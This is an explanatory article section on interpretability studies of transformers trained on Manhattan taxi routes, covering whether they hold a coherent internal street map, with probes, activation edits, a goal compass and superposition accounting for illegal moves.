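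Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported publicly that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

### Intersections and streets inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map in the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many rides when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is the intersection's feature, a direction in the model's 1,600-dimensional residual stream. At layer 18 of 48, matching a new activation to the nearest of these averages identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time.

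They then tested whether the model uses these features, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X and the goal is one move east. From another intersection, T, the goal is one move north. They subtracted X's feature from the activation at layer 11, added T's, and checked whether the model now chose north. In 200 such cases, the model made T's move 93% of the time with the edit, never without it, and 8% of the time when the edit used the features of random intersections. We lack this kind of evidence that Llama-2 uses its map.

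Teleportation using directions from a linear probe worked in at most 59% of cases. In the model trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection much more accurately than the averages did (92% against 54%) but was worse for teleportation. So the direction that best predicts a quantity may be a poor guide to what the network responds to.

To recover the streets, Beckmann and colleagues replaced most of the prompt with average activations, inserted one intersection's feature and gave the model a move. They then checked which of the 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

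This map, too, is a reconstruction that depends on the method. As a smaller model trained, its top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32%, while a probe that predicts the next intersection improved from 72% to 83%. The researchers trust the probe more, partly because the artificial prompt lacks the earlier positions the model normally uses. On the large model, the probe was right for 89.2% of moves from intersections held out of its training.

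### Latitude and longitude

The features also yield an ordinary map. A ridge probe fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988 for both. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the figures were 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude.

An R² of about 0.5 is high for an untrained network, and the averaging probably explains it. Random walks that pass through neighbouring intersections tend to start and finish in the same part of town. An untrained network gives each origin and destination a random vector, so averaging over many rides gives neighbouring intersections similar features. The gap between 0.5 and 0.988 is a better measure of what training added than 0.988 alone.

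Manhattan's shape also makes the task easier. The island is long, thin and tilted, so a probe that recovered only a place's position along its length would, by a rough calculation, reach an R² of about 0.99 for latitude and 0.95 for longitude. Even an R² of 0.988 for latitude leaves a typical north–south error of around 600 metres, or seven short blocks. The model distinguishes adjacent intersections almost perfectly, so it can't be relying on coordinates this imprecise to do so.

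The raw distances between features don't look much like a street plan either. At layer 18, features group mainly by which moves are legal. For 61% of intersections, the most similar feature belongs to an intersection with exactly the same legal moves, which may be in a different part of the city. Among intersections with the same legal moves, nearby ones have only slightly more similar features than distant ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.21 for the farthest fifth. The decoding claim therefore holds easily for latitude and longitude, but the distance claim holds only weakly.

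### The goal compass

Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the model's residual stream where the angle gives the bearing from the taxi to its goal. At layer 16, this goal compass has a median error of 18°, while random guesses would average 90°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18°.

Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the taxi often failed to arrive. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. For goals three to six moves away, 68% of rides still arrived, perhaps because a wandering taxi often comes across a nearby goal. Removing a random plane instead made almost no difference.

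The compass is good evidence that the model uses some spatial information, but Beckmann and colleagues have not shown that this includes the decoded latitude and longitude. The model could compute the bearing by comparing the coordinates of the taxi and the goal, and it seems implausible that it stores a separate bearing for each of some 21 million pairs of intersections. But it could also compare rough districts. Researchers could test this by shifting only the taxi's encoded latitude, from south of its goal to north of it, and checking whether the compass switches from northward to southward.

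The models trained on shortest routes also have a working compass, with a steering error of 23 to 26°, although their intersection features are much less distinct. So a model can have a working compass without highly distinct intersection features.

### How overlapping features lead to illegal moves

The random-walk model's internal map seems too good to explain its illegal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues trace to the way the model stores intersections. More than 4,500 features share a 1,600-dimensional space, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. On average, a feature is only 48° from its nearest neighbour.

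When the taxi reaches an intersection, the model writes a signal of strength s along that intersection's feature. This also activates every overlapping feature. If the cosine of the angle between the true feature and a wrong one is c, the wrong feature's reading is cs, which is (1 − c)s below the true feature's. Noise from the rest of the computation raises some readings and lowers others. The table applies this formula to signal strengths and cosines that Beckmann and colleagues report.

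| Situation | Signal strength | Lead over a similar feature (c = 0.65) | Lead over an unrelated feature (c = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable position | about 450 | 158 | 414 |
| Harmless slip | 360 | 126 | 331 |
| Slip that causes an illegal move | 244 | 85 | 224 |
| Position code fully corrupted | 171 | 60 | 157 |

In harmless slips, the noise typically shifts a reading by about 56. When the signal is at full strength, a similar feature can occasionally read higher than the true one, but an unrelated feature almost never does. As the signal weakens, unrelated features can also read higher, because there are thousands of them. If their noise were independent, the largest shift among them would typically be around 200, more than the lead of 157 in the last row.

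If the wrong feature wins but is similar to the right one, the model's move is usually still legal, because similar features tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. The model also works out each position partly from the positions before it, which often corrects an error within a few moves. If an unrelated feature wins, the model may choose a turn that does not exist at the taxi's actual location.

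The signal weakens sharply and tends to fail late in a ride when the goal is still far away. Training walks typically start nine moves from their destination, while the random pairs used for Vafa and colleagues' map are typically 32 moves apart. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these test rides, but account for 57% of the illegal moves. Noise increases with the number of moves taken. Distance to the destination also seems to matter in its own right, since replacing a near destination with a far one while keeping the route unchanged weakened the signal in 87% of cases.

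Several edits support this account. Adding a wrong intersection's feature to healthy activations caused up to 48% of next moves to be illegal, and each of those moves would have been legal at the intersection whose feature was added. Adding a random direction of the same strength caused at most 12% to be illegal. Clearing the noise from activations just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

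Beckmann and colleagues also added the correct intersection's feature after every move, throughout whole rides.

| Test | Unedited model | Position signal strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Arrivals despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The explanation works best for illegal moves on rides between random pairs, which produced the tangled map. Most detour failures remained after the edit, and some of those rides had ended at the wrong place without an illegal turn. The edit also gives the model the true position, which the researchers calculated from the moves. It therefore shows that later layers can make good use of a strong position signal, but not that the model could produce one unaided.

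### A behavioural failure with a faithful map

Beckmann and colleagues dispute what the behavioural tests imply about the map, not that the model fails. Vafa and colleagues define recovery by output, so a model recovers the street plan only if the routes it can produce are exactly the legal ones. By that definition, the random-walk model fails to recover the plan, however well its activations represent the map.

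Those failures do not show that this model's internal map is incoherent. The clearest evidence comes from the compression test, in which Vafa and colleagues took a failed pair as a sign that the model had not recognised that two routes led to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures arose later, during the long continuations.

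A high compression score can also mislead, because a model can get one by predicting the same illegal moves after both routes. Early in its training, the smaller model scored 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

The defence applies only to models trained on random walks. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections from the averages, and their street probe was right for 24% of moves. For that model, the internal evidence mostly agrees with the original conclusion. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained new models on the shortest routes, some of them to predict several turns at once. A probe correctly identified the current intersection 93 to 97% of the time, but compression stayed between 0.11 and 0.14.

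The same contrast between training on random walks and training on shortest paths appears on a much smaller scale. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on four-by-four grids with new place names each time. In the model trained on random walks, erasing the activations of all past direction words made no difference from layer 8 onwards, so the model had already computed its position by then. Models trained to find shortest paths relied on those words through every layer.

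Longer training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data, because performance had not settled after one. They also trained one network to predict its own next activation. The map that Vafa and colleagues' algorithm drew for that network had only a few false streets, most of them local. The tangle in the original map was therefore partly due to incomplete training.

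### From taxi routes to ordinary text

The taxi model is a favourable case for finding a map because its whole task is to move through one small city, each intersection has its own token, and nearly every prediction depends on where the taxi is. A language model has a much broader task, splits most place names into several tokens, and rarely has to update a position after each word. The success of the teleportation edit is therefore not evidence that Llama-2 uses its latitude direction.

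The difference in training data may be even larger. Random walks visit streets in every order and without a purpose, while people write about places for a reason, so ordinary text is more like the shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same difference between random and purposeful data in Othello, where a model trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.

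They also gave language models a version of the compression test based on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 when different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible. The score reflects a real inconsistency in the answers, but given the taxi case, we can't infer from it whether the model lacked a representation of the seating or had one and used it unreliably. To find out, researchers would need to read and edit the activations, as Beckmann and colleagues did.

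Overlapping features probably affect language models too, since they have far more than 4,500 things to represent. If language models group places the way the taxi model groups intersections, a model that confused two Danish towns would still answer most questions about country, language and currency correctly, and would make mistakes only on questions about the towns themselves. That would fit the pattern in models' written answers, where the country is right but the city is wrong, but none of the studies discussed here has traced those errors to overlapping features.
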